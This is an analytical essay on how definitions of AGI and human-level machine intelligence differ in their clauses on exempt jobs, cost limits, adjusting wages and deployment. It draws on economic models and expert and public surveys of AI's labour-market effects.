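Strong redundancy entails perfect substitutability by definition, and in a competitive economy it also entails weak redundancy. Weak redundancy entails neither of the others. As an example, Korinek and Juelfs describe an economy where a human must switch on the machines every morning. Production stops without her, so machines are not perfect substitutes. But if millions of people compete for a few such jobs, the wage can fall below what they need to live on.

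"Most people can no longer earn a living by working" does not require "machines can do every occupation", because a single job that must be done by a human, such as switch-presser or priest, would prevent the second. A forecaster could therefore give the first a 40% chance by 2070 and FAOL without an exemption only 5%. Nostalgic jobs prevent weak redundancy only if demand for them is high enough to keep wages up throughout the economy.

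### What a preference costs, and how it can change

People who prefer a human will choose one only if they are willing to pay the extra cost. Suppose a human therapist charges $150 a session and an equally skilled machine costs $10. A client who would pay up to $60 extra for a human chooses the machine, while one who would pay up to $200 extra chooses the human. Some human therapists keep their jobs, but far fewer than one would expect from a survey in which both clients said they would rather talk to a person.

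Whether machines are "better than human workers" can also depend on the client's tastes. Judged by each client's own choice, machines are better for the first client and worse for the second. The exemption clause excludes the preference for humans, so the answer becomes the same for both. The machine is equally skilled, so it needs only a small further improvement to be both better and cheaper for everyone.

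Laws that reserve jobs for humans also have drawbacks. If machines judge cases more accurately than people, a court that keeps human judges will produce more wrongful convictions, and voters may eventually object. But they may also accept those errors, especially if they want someone they can hold accountable. As AI improves, keeping such a law does more harm, but that doesn't make its repeal inevitable.

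In Boston University's *Survey* (2022), Americans aged 18 to 34 were more than 30 percentage points more receptive than those aged 55 or over to AI replacing people in several jobs, including trial judge and spiritual adviser. If young people keep their views, opposition will shrink as they replace their elders. But they may become more cautious with age, and a single survey cannot show which will happen. Riley, quoted in the SUFE article, warns that opinion could also turn against automation because people may be less comfortable once it "actually starts happening".

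### "All" compared with "90%"

A percentage threshold allows for some human-only jobs, though perhaps not enough. The table shows what "all occupations" and "90% of occupations" would require if the law reserved for humans the 12% of Friis and Riley's 940 occupations (about 113) that the public considers off-limits to AI.

| Treatment of the 113 reserved jobs | "All occupations" | "90% of occupations" |
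|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Impossible | Impossible, because the other 827 are only 88% |
| Ignore the human aspect | All 827 others, and the rest of the work in the 113 | Any 846 of the 940, judged without the human aspect |
| Drop the jobs | All 827 others | 745 of the 827 others |
| Count them as automated | All 827 others | 733 of the 827 others |

Without an exemption, AI would miss the 90% threshold by two percentage points and would also miss the 95% threshold in the general version of Muehlhauser's definition. It could still meet the 70% threshold in his job-market version. But if the law also protected every occupation that the public was unwilling to automate even with better AI, about 42% of the list, 70% would be impossible too. A 90% threshold can therefore still be met if a few unusual jobs, such as juror and footballer, are reserved for humans, but not if there is a widespread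 preference for human care, teaching or judgment.

Friis and Riley also found that occupations facing public resistance tend to pay more, so a 90% threshold could be harder to reach if it counts wages than if it counts workers.

The Astral Codex Ten definition of AGI avoids most of these difficulties with the phrase "intelligent enough", because an AI can be intelligent enough to be a judge even in a country that will never appoint an AI to the job.

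## Cost limits and wages that adjust

HLMI and FAOL both require machines to work more cheaply than people. But wages aren't fixed, and machines that can do people's jobs are likely to change them. AI can therefore start or stop meeting the cost requirement without any change in what it can do.

### The order of the cost clauses

Definitions that compare the machine's cost with a worker's use limits like these, from loosest to strictest:

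- No limit: the machine can do the work at some cost.
- A multiple of human cost, such as Muehlhauser's 10,000 times or the Forecasting Research Institute's five times.
- Human cost or less.
- Less than human cost, as in "more cheaply than human workers".

If definitions differ only in their cost limits, each one requires all those with looser limits. A machine that does a task for less than a person can do it at some cost, so "cheaper" requires "possible". But "possible" doesn't require "cheaper", because a machine might be able to diagnose any illness but cost a million dollars per patient.

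According to AI Impacts, human-level AI without a cost limit is relevant to how people will respond to it, while human-level AI at the same cost as a human is relevant to the labor market and economic growth.

The two strictest limits differ only when the machine and the worker cost exactly the same. This case matters because competition can push wages to the machine's cost.

### A price in dollars

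Some definitions set a maximum price instead. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, announced prizes for analysis of AI. To explain AGI, he asked readers to imagine that for any human in any job, some computer program "can do the same job for $25/hr or less". He gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100.

The definition also counts AGI as developed once AI systems power a "comparably profound transformation", even if they cannot do every job. Beckstead thought AI that could automate scientific and technological progress would probably qualify.

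The grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest that set the cost limit relative to wages. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in this contest, went back to a dollar limit of less than $25 an hour.

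AI can meet either limit without meeting the other. Suppose farmhands in one country earn $5 an hour and anesthesiologists in another earn $150. If AI can do every job for $20 an hour, it meets the $25 limit but not the human-cost limit, because the farmhands cost less. If it does farm work for $4, anesthesia for $100 and every other job for less than people charge, it meets the human-cost limit but not the $25 limit. Meeting the $25 limit would guarantee meeting the human-cost limit if every worker cost at least $25 an hour, and the reverse would hold if every worker cost at most $25.

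In this case, changing the limit probably had little effect on the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that running an AGI would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, assuming the earlier steps in their argument had succeeded. They estimated that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most about a hundredfold. AGI would then meet the limit only if it needed at least about 1,000 times less computing than a brain. They gave an 80% chance that its needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. If this uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of meeting the limit is about 17%, close to their 16%. With a limit of $100 an hour, the required reduction would be about 250 times and the chance about 22%. Their final estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 would rise from 0.4% to about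 0.5%.

### How wages move the benchmark

Let r be the price of a unit of computing, c_i the units an AI needs for task i, w the hourly wage, and h_i the hours a human needs. AI is cheaper at the task when

r·c_i < w·h_i,

or in other words when w > r·c_i/h_i. The right-hand side is the cost of replacing one hour of human work on that task. To be cheaper at every task, AI needs the wage to be above even the highest of these replacement costs:

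w > r · max(c_i/h_i).

Suppose there are three tasks, and everyone can do all of them. Replacing an hour of human work costs $0.20 in coding, $2 in research and $20 in plumbing, where the $20 includes the cost of the robot.

At a wage of $30, AI is cheaper at everything, so employers who can use it have no reason to hire anyone. People who want work must accept lower pay. When the wage falls to $20, a human plumber costs the same as an AI one, and employers are willing to hire people again. If plumbing can employ everyone who wants a job, the wage stays at $20, because at $19 all customers would want human plumbers and would bid the wage back up. AI is still cheaper at coding and research but only equal at plumbing, so it no longer does "every task more cheaply", although it is as capable as before.

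If the law sets a minimum wage of $25, people cannot offer to work for $20. AI then stays cheaper at every task, and people who want jobs are unemployed. AI could therefore be cheaper than people at every task in one country but not in another with identical machines, just because the first has a minimum wage.

The AI Impacts instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, suggests comparing machines with workers at the wages paid before employers adopt the machines, $30 in the example. On that reading, HLMI has arrived. But employers adopt some machines before others have been developed, so wages may change before machines can do the last task. If the cost of AI plumbing falls gradually from $40 and wages adjust at once, the cost meets the plumber's wage at $30 and the two fall together, so AI is never cheaper at plumbing. If wages take two years to adjust, AI is cheaper at every task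 in the meantime. Whether the milestone ever arrives can therefore depend on how quickly wages respond.

### When the example changes

If there isn't enough plumbing work at $20 an hour to employ everyone, the wage falls further, and customers order more repairs because they are cheaper. The wage might settle at $12, with humans doing all the plumbing. AI then fails even the limit of "human cost or less", because it costs $20 for work that people do for $12. If people still lacked work, the wage could fall to $2, where they would also be competitive in research.

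A higher price of computing lets wages rise. If r doubles, replacing an hour of plumbing with AI costs $40, so a flexible wage can rise to $40. In the country with the $25 minimum wage, AI was cheaper than people at everything before the price rose. Afterwards, people are cheaper at plumbing until competition for plumbers raises their pay to $40.

Very cheap AI can make the milestone more durable. Suppose AI can replace an hour of human work in any task for at most $1, but a person needs $3 an hour to live. If nobody can or will work for less than $3, wages can't fall below that, and AI stays cheaper at every task as long as replacing an hour of work costs less than $3. But people with other income might still work for $1.

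Jobs kept for humans by preference can also create such a floor. If customers will pay $30 an hour for enough human therapists to employ everyone, nobody needs to accept $20 for plumbing. AI then remains cheaper at coding, research and plumbing, and the clients' preference for a human therapist doesn't count under the exemption clause. A society that insists on human service may therefore satisfy "every task more cheaply", with the exemption, for longer than one that doesn't.

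### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar limit on wages for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing, that the supply of computing grows without bound, and that markets are competitive. To grow indefinitely, an economy must keep expanding "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, or else the value of that work rises without limit. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which perhaps includes hospitality and the arts.

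In the long run, computers do all of the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If computers also do the work that is hardest to replicate among the tasks open to people with skill s, the wage of those people approaches

W(s) = A · max α(ω).

A is the price of a unit of computing, and α(ω) is the computing needed to replicate a unit of human work of type ω. This is the threshold r · max(c_i/h_i) in other symbols. People specialize in the task where they save the most computing, and their wage equals the price of the computing they save. In the example, everyone becomes a plumber and earns $20 an hour.

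People who do the supplementary work that computers leave to them earn less than this maximum. Restrepo explains that this work already has too many workers, so their wages are too low to make replacing them with computers worthwhile, as with the $12 plumbers.

His two paths to this outcome differ on whether AI is ever cheaper than workers at every task. If computing is scarce, AI takes over the hardest task of each skill only when the wage has risen to the cost of the computing, so the wage and that cost are equal from the start. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, the last breakthrough makes AI cheaper at every task, but only until the wage drops, which in the model happens immediately.

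A limit on wages need not make workers poorer than they are now. Restrepo shows that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He argues that a small group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much per person as before. If wages outside were lower, moving workers into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible in an already efficient economy. Still, labor's share of income approaches zero because output keeps growing with computing while wages do not.

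The argument assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. If farms and factories in the zone also need land or energy, they must compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks this competition would do limited damage, partly because AI could expand the supply of such resources.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, gives more weight to this problem. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can substitute for people in all labor tasks, including physical tasks and any new ones. He writes output as

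Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is technology, L is labor (including AGIs), K is capital and W is land or some other resource that investment cannot expand. When L and K both grow by a factor of n and technology stays the same, wages change by a factor of n^(−c). If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half, so technology would have to double to keep them level.

Barnett thinks technology may advance quickly enough to keep wages above subsistence for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by even 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy without AGI, wages cannot stay below subsistence because workers would starve, and the resulting shortage of labor would push wages back up. AGIs would remove this protection, since they could do the work and might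 need less energy than a person. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125, after allowing for regulation and customers who prefer humans.

The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different assumptions about scarcity. Restrepo's result about total wages assumes that no other resource is scarce, while Barnett's long-run argument assumes that at least one is. Neither model shows how soon land or energy would become scarce enough to matter, so Barnett's probabilities are largely his own judgment. He also thinks people might live comfortably on investments or welfare, so low wages need not mean poverty.

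### Wages that fall before full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people. They divide work into tiny tasks of different complexity. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. For simplicity, they assume that one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor on any automated task.

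Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. People earn more than capital as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Otherwise, so few tasks are left for people that some people must work on automated tasks, where they earn no more than the capital that could replace them. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85%, and they equal the return on capital when machines can do 10/11 (91%) of tasks.

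More automation can therefore stop a cost clause from being met. Suppose the milestone is "machines do 80% of tasks more cheaply than people" and capital stays at ten times labor. When machines can do 85% of tasks, the right-hand side is 5.7, so people cost more than machines and the milestone is met. When machines can do 95%, it is 19, so people and machines cost the same on every automated task and the milestone is no longer met. If capital then grew to 20 times labor, people would cost more and the milestone would be met again. The tie covers all automated tasks only because people and machines are equally productive at each of them in the model. If tasks differed more, as in the plumbing example, the tie might affect only a few.

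Korinek and Suh simulate a similar recovery. A burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks remain hard to automate, and wages rise again after enough capital has accumulated. Wages do not recover in their scenarios with full automation within 5 or 20 years. They also find that reserving enough jobs for humans can keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

### The dispute over comparative advantage

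A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less other output by doing it than someone else would. She can have one even if she is worse than the other person at every task. In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that people could therefore keep well-paid jobs even when AI is better at everything, as long as something limits the amount of AI but not the number of people. He suggests computing power.

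Suppose a gigaflop of computing can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour-long appointment or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 worth of care in the same time. AI is five times better at medicine, but matching the doctor's $200 of care would take a fifth of a gigaflop, which could have produced $400 of engineering. The doctor is therefore cheaper at any fee below $400. AI is better at both jobs but not cheaper at both, so this economy has not reached HLMI.

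Smith's critics mostly object to his conclusions about pay. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* argues that comparative advantage explains who should do which task, not what anyone earns. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, yet Europe now has about 90% fewer of them than in 1890. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* likewise points out that the theory is consistent with people keeping a few tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Steve Newman goes further in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet), arguing that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that do not hold in a world with strong AI.

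Smith partly agrees. He says good jobs are possible but not guaranteed, and that horses lost out because they competed with machines for scarce resources such as urban land. AI could harm people in the same way by driving up the price of energy, so he favors limits on how much energy and land data centers may use. He doubts energy will be the only constraint, because chip factories are also very expensive and hard to build.

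Noahpinion and Restrepo disagree more deeply about r, the price of computing. Noahpinion argues that r, meaning the value of computing's best alternative use, keeps rising as society gets richer, which would let wages rise too. In Restrepo's model, r levels off because once computers can do all bottleneck work, each additional unit of computing adds the same amount of output. The wage limit then stops rising, however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo also rejects the idea that people and AI must specialize in different tasks. In trade between a very large country and a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative price, and Restrepo's argument treats AI as the large country.

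If wages can fall far enough and people will still work, there is some task at which AI is not cheaper, whether the wage is $200 an hour or 20 cents. Defenders of comparative advantage can therefore cast doubt on "every task more cheaply" without claiming that comparative advantage guarantees a living wage, which the critics are right to say it does not.

### Work that loses its value

Which work counts as economically valuable can also change. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) objects to definitions in which AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". He argues that work becomes less valuable once machines do it, and that people find new work, as they did when most left farming.

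The price effect alone can reverse such a milestone. Suppose employers pay $10 trillion a year for work, and machines become better than people at tasks worth $6 trillion, or 60% of the total. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%. If the amount of each kind of work stays the same, the automated tasks are now worth $0.6 trillion and the rest $4 trillion, so machines outperform people at only 13% of work by value. If customers instead bought ten times as much of the cheaper work, its share would still be 60%.

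Togelius also considers it preposterous to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. This argument is less convincing. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs combine old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for example, involves deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging it, and people did all of these long before AI. If machines can do each task and combine them, a new job title gives people no advantage. Barnett's definition includes future tasks, so newly invented work cannot fall outside it. Togelius's objection therefore works against definitions based on the current value of work, but not against all economic definitions.

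### "First reached" and "holds now"

A milestone that depends on wages or prices can be met one year and not the next. Smith imagines that "doctor" might change from a human job to an AI job and then back a decade later, as the best alternative uses of AI become more valuable. Restrepo simplifies the analysis of the transition by assuming that such reversals don't happen, so the analysis is not evidence that they won't.

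For such milestones, "AI has become cheaper at every task by 2040" and "AI is cheaper at every task in 2040" need separate forecasts. The probability of the first cannot fall as the year gets later, but the probability of the second can, so it may cross 50% more than once and give no single median date. A milestone defined as "possible at some cost" is less likely to be reversed, because people rarely forget how to build something.

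Entailment still constrains both kinds of forecast, as long as the forecaster doesn't mix them. Being cheaper at every task requires being cheaper at plumbing, so the first cannot be more likely than the second, either to have happened by 2040 or to be true in 2040. But a forecaster can consistently give a 50% chance that AI will have become cheaper at every task by 2040 and only a 15% chance that it will be cheaper at plumbing in 2040, if she expects that plumbers' wages may fall between the time AI becomes cheaper and 2040.

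The rule that AI reaches "every task" on the later of its dates for thinking work and physical work also works only if the first milestone still holds when AI reaches the second. Suppose AI becomes cheaper than people at all thinking work in 2035, office wages fall until the costs are equal from 2037 on, and robots become cheaper than people at all physical work in 2040. AI has reached both milestones by 2040, but it has never been cheaper at both kinds of work at the same time. If milestones can lapse, the later date is only the earliest possible date for "every task".

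### Fixing the benchmark

One fix is to compare the machine's cost with wages in a base year, adjusted for inflation. Another is to set a fixed price, also adjusted for inflation. The table applies these and the other limits to the three tasks, taking $30 as the base-year wage. A limit is met only if it holds for all three tasks.

| Situation | At most 5 times the wage | At most the wage | Below the wage | At most $25 | Below the base-year wage |
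|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage still $30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wage falls to $20 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum wage of $25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too little plumbing work, wage falls to $12 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing price doubles, wage rises to $40 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Cost limits based on base-year wages or fixed prices remove the effect of falling wages but not of more expensive computing, so a milestone that has been met can still stop being met. These limits also no longer show whether an employer would choose the machine. At a wage of $12, people do all the plumbing even though AI costs less than the base-year wage. In a much richer economy with wages of $80, employers might replace everyone with machines that cost $50 an hour, even though that is too expensive to meet either limit.

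A base-year wage works better than a single price when jobs differ widely in pay, but it requires a wage figure for each job. A fixed price is easier to check, but it must be stated in a particular year's dollars. If inflation averaged 2.5%, $25 in 2043 would buy only about what $15 bought in 2022.

A cost limit set as a multiple of the current wage allows for moderate wage changes without needing a base year. AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times human cost in every row of the table, and would exceed it only if the plumbers' wage fell below $4. However, AI that costs four times as much as people would also meet this limit, and employers would have no reason to switch to it.

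A fixed list of today's tasks avoids Togelius's objection, because machines keep credit for work that has since become cheap or disappeared. Zhang and colleagues' definition comes close to using such a list. But an old list may not represent a later economy well.

For a forecast of technical progress, the best combination seems to be a fixed list, base-year wages and the words "first reached". The result still depends on the price of computing, but not on minimum wages, unemployment or the invention of new jobs. A forecast of whether people will be able to earn a living needs to use current wages instead, and should refer to a particular year.

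## Feasible, built, demonstrated and deployed

Even when forecasters agree on the tasks and the cost limit, they may date a milestone differently because they have different stages of the technology in mind. An AI system that interprets between doctors and patients as accurately as professional interpreters could be in any of these states:

| State | What is true of the AI interpreter |
|---|---|
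| Feasible | Somebody could build it |
| Built | It exists, perhaps only inside one company |
| Demonstrated | It has matched professional interpreters in a test |
| Deployed | Most hospitals use it |
| Visible in statistics | The number of working interpreters has halved |

These states can be many years apart, and they need not arrive in this order.

### What "feasible" means

Grace and colleagues counted an individual task as feasible if a top lab could get AI to do it in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to. A task can therefore be feasible for decades while no machine does it, because no lab thinks it is worth the money.

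The one-year limit matters because with unlimited time for research a lab could perhaps build almost anything. The HLMI and FAOL definitions mention feasibility without repeating the limit, and it is hard to apply to "every task". Suppose machines still cannot do 10,000 tasks, but a top team could automate any one of them in six months. Each task is feasible, yet a hundred such teams would need 50 years to automate them all. FAOL requires that machines "could be built" for "any occupation". If that means each occupation considered separately, FAOL could arrive decades before all the machines exist.

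Other wordings seem to require that the machines exist. Zhang and colleagues asked one group, "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" Someone who thinks labs will be able to build the machines by 2040 but won't finish them until 2060 could date HLMI to either year, depending on how she reads "exists".

Feasibility is also hard to check. In a review of methods for predicting automation, Epoch AI notes that the strongest sign that AI can automate a task is somebody actually automating it, and that predictions can be hard to falsify if they ignore deployment. If nobody has built the interpreter by 2040, a forecaster who expected it to be feasible by 2030 can still say that a lab could have built it.

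### From use back to feasibility

Hospitals cannot use or test an interpreter that does not exist, and nobody can build one that is impossible to build. For the same system and the same standard, therefore,

T(feasible) ≤ T(built) ≤ T(deployed) and T(built) ≤ T(demonstrated).

Read literally, AI Impacts' definition of feasibility does not quite cover every system that exists. A hospital chain might train an AI interpreter on 20 years of private recordings that no leading lab could replace within a year, and the definition would not count that system as feasible. Respondents would presumably count any system that exists.

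Deployment and demonstration do not require each other. Hospitals might buy an AI interpreter that nobody has compared with professional interpreters, or refuse to buy one that has passed every test.

The chain does not hold in reverse either. A lab may decline to build a feasible system, and people may decline to use one that exists. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans from late 2025. About 75% rated AI at least as good as humans at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for tasks like this. Their employers may decide otherwise, so the survey is only weak evidence about actual use.

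### Deployment at a lower standard

A system may be used even if it is worse than a human, as long as somebody finds it good enough. Suppose a human interpreter costs a hospital $60 a visit and makes a serious mistake in 1% of visits, while a machine costs $2 and makes one in 3% of visits. If each mistake costs the hospital $1,000, the human costs $70 a visit in total and the machine $32, so the hospital switches to the machine despite its lower accuracy. It would keep the human only if each mistake cost more than $2,900, and it might switch even then if patients bore most of that cost.

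Wide use of AI in a job does not entail that AI does the job better and more cheaply than humans. For example, every hospital could use AI interpreters before any machine interprets better than a professional.

Hidden human help also breaks the chain. A vendor might pass the hardest tenth of conversations to people in a call center without telling the hospital. The hospital would believe that AI does all its interpreting, but the machines would not meet the requirement in HLMI and FAOL that they be "unaided".

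Programmers already use AI output that they do not fully trust. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* cites a survey of 1,149 developers in which only 4% fully trusted AI-generated code to work correctly. Only 48% fully agreed that they always check it before adding it to a project.

A deployment milestone also needs a threshold for how often people use AI. Tech Trenches cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which 52% of US workers used AI at work at least a few times a year and 15% used it every day, up from 4% in 2023. A milestone of half of workers using AI would therefore have been met if use a few times a year counts, but would be far from met if it requires daily use.

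### Milestones that wait for an event

Some definitions require an event outside the AI system, such as a test, an announcement or a panel's agreement. These milestones can be reached long after a system has the required capability, or never.

If an AI interpreter can match professional interpreters in 2032 but nobody organizes a trial until 2041, the milestone "AI matches professional interpreters in a published trial" is met nine years after the capability exists, and it is never met if nobody pays for a trial.

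An announcement clause, like the one for narrower milestones in Zhang and colleagues' survey, has a similar effect, because a company may not disclose a system it has built. *Anthropic 内部调查*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's employees often try unreleased models. Employees can therefore know about a capability before anyone outside the company can confirm it.

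The Forecasting Research Institute dates AGI to the year when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. Suppose AI meets the Institute's definition in 2042. If 45% of panelists accept this at once and the next 10% accept it only in 2048, the forecast date is 2048. The panel could also agree too early, if impressive products convince most members in 2038 while AI still falls short in a few occupations. The panel's agreement therefore neither requires AGI nor follows from it. Inferring one from the other requires assuming that the panel judges correctly and, for dates, promptly.

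The voting rule matters too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked which of three descriptions of AI progress a panel of experts would choose most often at the end of 2030. A description could win with 36% of the votes if the others got 33% and 31%, but it would fail the Institute's test, which requires more than half. The vote has a fixed date, so a slow panel cannot postpone the result. But the result may be wrong if labs have capabilities that the experts don't know about.

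### Milestones defined by effects

Transformative AI, like very fast economic growth or a collapse in employment, is an outcome milestone, because it depends on what happens in the world and not only on what machines can do. None of these outcomes requires human-level AI (here, AI that can do every job as well as people), and human-level AI requires none of them:

| Outcome | Human-level AI without the outcome | The outcome without human-level AI |
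|---|---|---|
| Transformation of society | Governments confine the AI to a few laboratories | AI designs cheap fusion reactors and new medicines but cannot run a school |
| Very fast growth | Energy shortages and regulation keep growth at 3% | AI does 80% of the work, and people move to the rest |
| Collapse in employment | Wages fall until employers want people again | People live on income from less capable AI and stop working |

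NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, as saying that amazing AI has no economic impact if "nobody uses it", which is the point behind the first counterexample.

If AI does 80% of the work, output can grow fivefold before production needs more people, by the same reasoning that Binder applies to one task in 20. Over 15 years, that is about 11% growth a year. This reasoning assumes that there are enough machines and that people can retrain, but not that AI can do everything.

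Researchers who take explosive growth seriously also think human-level AI could arrive without it. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor.

A definition that names only a statistic can be met without AI. US economic growth averaged 4.06% a year during the postwar boom from 1951 to 1973. The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, fell from 63.3% to 60.1% between February and April 2020 because of Covid-19. Adding "because of AI" to the definition excludes such cases, but applying it then requires estimating what would have happened without AI.

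A statistic can also stay the same when the event it is meant to detect happens. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 59 have jobs and 3 are looking for one, so participation is 62%. If AI replaces 20 of the workers and all 20 look for new jobs, participation is still 62%, although unemployment has risen from 5% to 37%.

Fast growth and a collapse in employment don't require each other either. In the most extreme Anthropic scenario that NPR describes, the economy grows at more than seven times its current pace. Nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, but most people are still working.

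### Forecasts that separate capability from effect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organizations, and 38 superforecasters. They asked for economic forecasts twice, once overall and once assuming that AI follows a particular scenario through 2030.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. No human freelance programmer can outperform it, research that would have taken years takes days or months, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. A capability counts only if a system exists that is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's 2025 salary for the same time. The system must have been built, but it doesn't have to be in use. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could prevent its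 use.

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the US.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049, overall | The same, if progress is rapid | Labor force participation, 2050, overall | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
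| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |

Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the economists expected it to be about 59% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. They attributed part of the later decline to an aging population. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and estimate that AI would reduce the labor force by roughly 10 million people by 2050.

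The median economist therefore expects neither very fast growth nor a collapse in employment, even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030. These expectations are consistent with the scenario, which entails neither outcome. The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. That is a good reason to expect modest effects by 2030, but it is less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adopt the machines. There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. Karger and colleagues' pooled forecast from the economists for the rapid scenario gave roughly a one in seven chance that participation in 2050 would be below 45%.

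The Anthropic survey by Sacher and colleagues divides the path from capability to effect into more steps. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the survey asked separately about capability, adoption, autonomy, time savings and whether displaced workers find new jobs. The capability questions covered eight tasks, from everyday emails to Nobel-level discoveries. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it.

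On average, employed US adults thought AI would be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, and Anthropic's staff thought it would be able to do 75% of theirs. But IT之家 reports that most of the staff expected unemployment of just over 12% or more in 2030, compared with 4.2% now, and most US workers expected about 8% or less. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 95% of the staff expected Anthropic to have more employees within a year. People who expect AI to be able to do most of their work evidently don't conclude that most workers will lose their jobs.

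Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into an economic model. According to PyTorchKR, the model's median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. These are not the respondents' own growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for growth forecasts, and the median was 2.4% a year for 2025 to 2029. The samples and periods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the model's assumptions about how capability turns into output.

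The surveys also found different reasons why forecasts differ. Sacher and colleagues found that the public and the staff linked automation of their own work to unemployment in much the same way. The groups differed in their beliefs about AI, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference in growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, not about how soon it would arrive. Both findings could be right, since one study compares two groups and the other compares individual experts. But the Anthropic growth figures use the same model for everyone, so they cannot reveal disagreement about whether the model is right.

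### How quickly deployment follows

One argument for expecting fast deployment is that competition forces it. If an agency with AI interpreters charges $20 a visit and its rivals charge $60, the rivals must adopt AI or lose their customers. This requires that customers can compare the services and switch, that the law allows the AI, and that there is enough computing power to run it. These conditions often hold for software sold to businesses, but they are less likely to hold for a court or a public hospital, which no cheaper rival can put out of business.

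The argument for slow deployment is that institutions take time to change. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026) reports a talk by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months, but that firms need costly reorganization before they become more productive. For example, a large company may have to combine data that its departments keep apart before a model has enough information to be useful. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that he also expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than it improves. Both men work for a company that sells AI, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the delay.

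However, delays in deploying today's AI may be a poor guide to delays after HLMI. Combining databases, rewriting procedures and training staff are tasks, so machines that can do every task can do them. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories that needed them. But deployment can also depend on permission, which is not a task that machines can complete, and a hospital board can take years to approve a system that could be ready for use in a day.

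Both arguments are bridging assumptions, because the meaning of "feasible" settles nothing about how soon people will use a system. If competition limits the delay to d years, it sets a minimum for the probability of deployment. If institutions cause a delay of at least e years, they set a maximum:

P(deployed by t + d) ≥ P(feasible by t) − P(delay longer than d)

P(deployed by t) ≤ P(feasible by t − e) + P(delay shorter than e)

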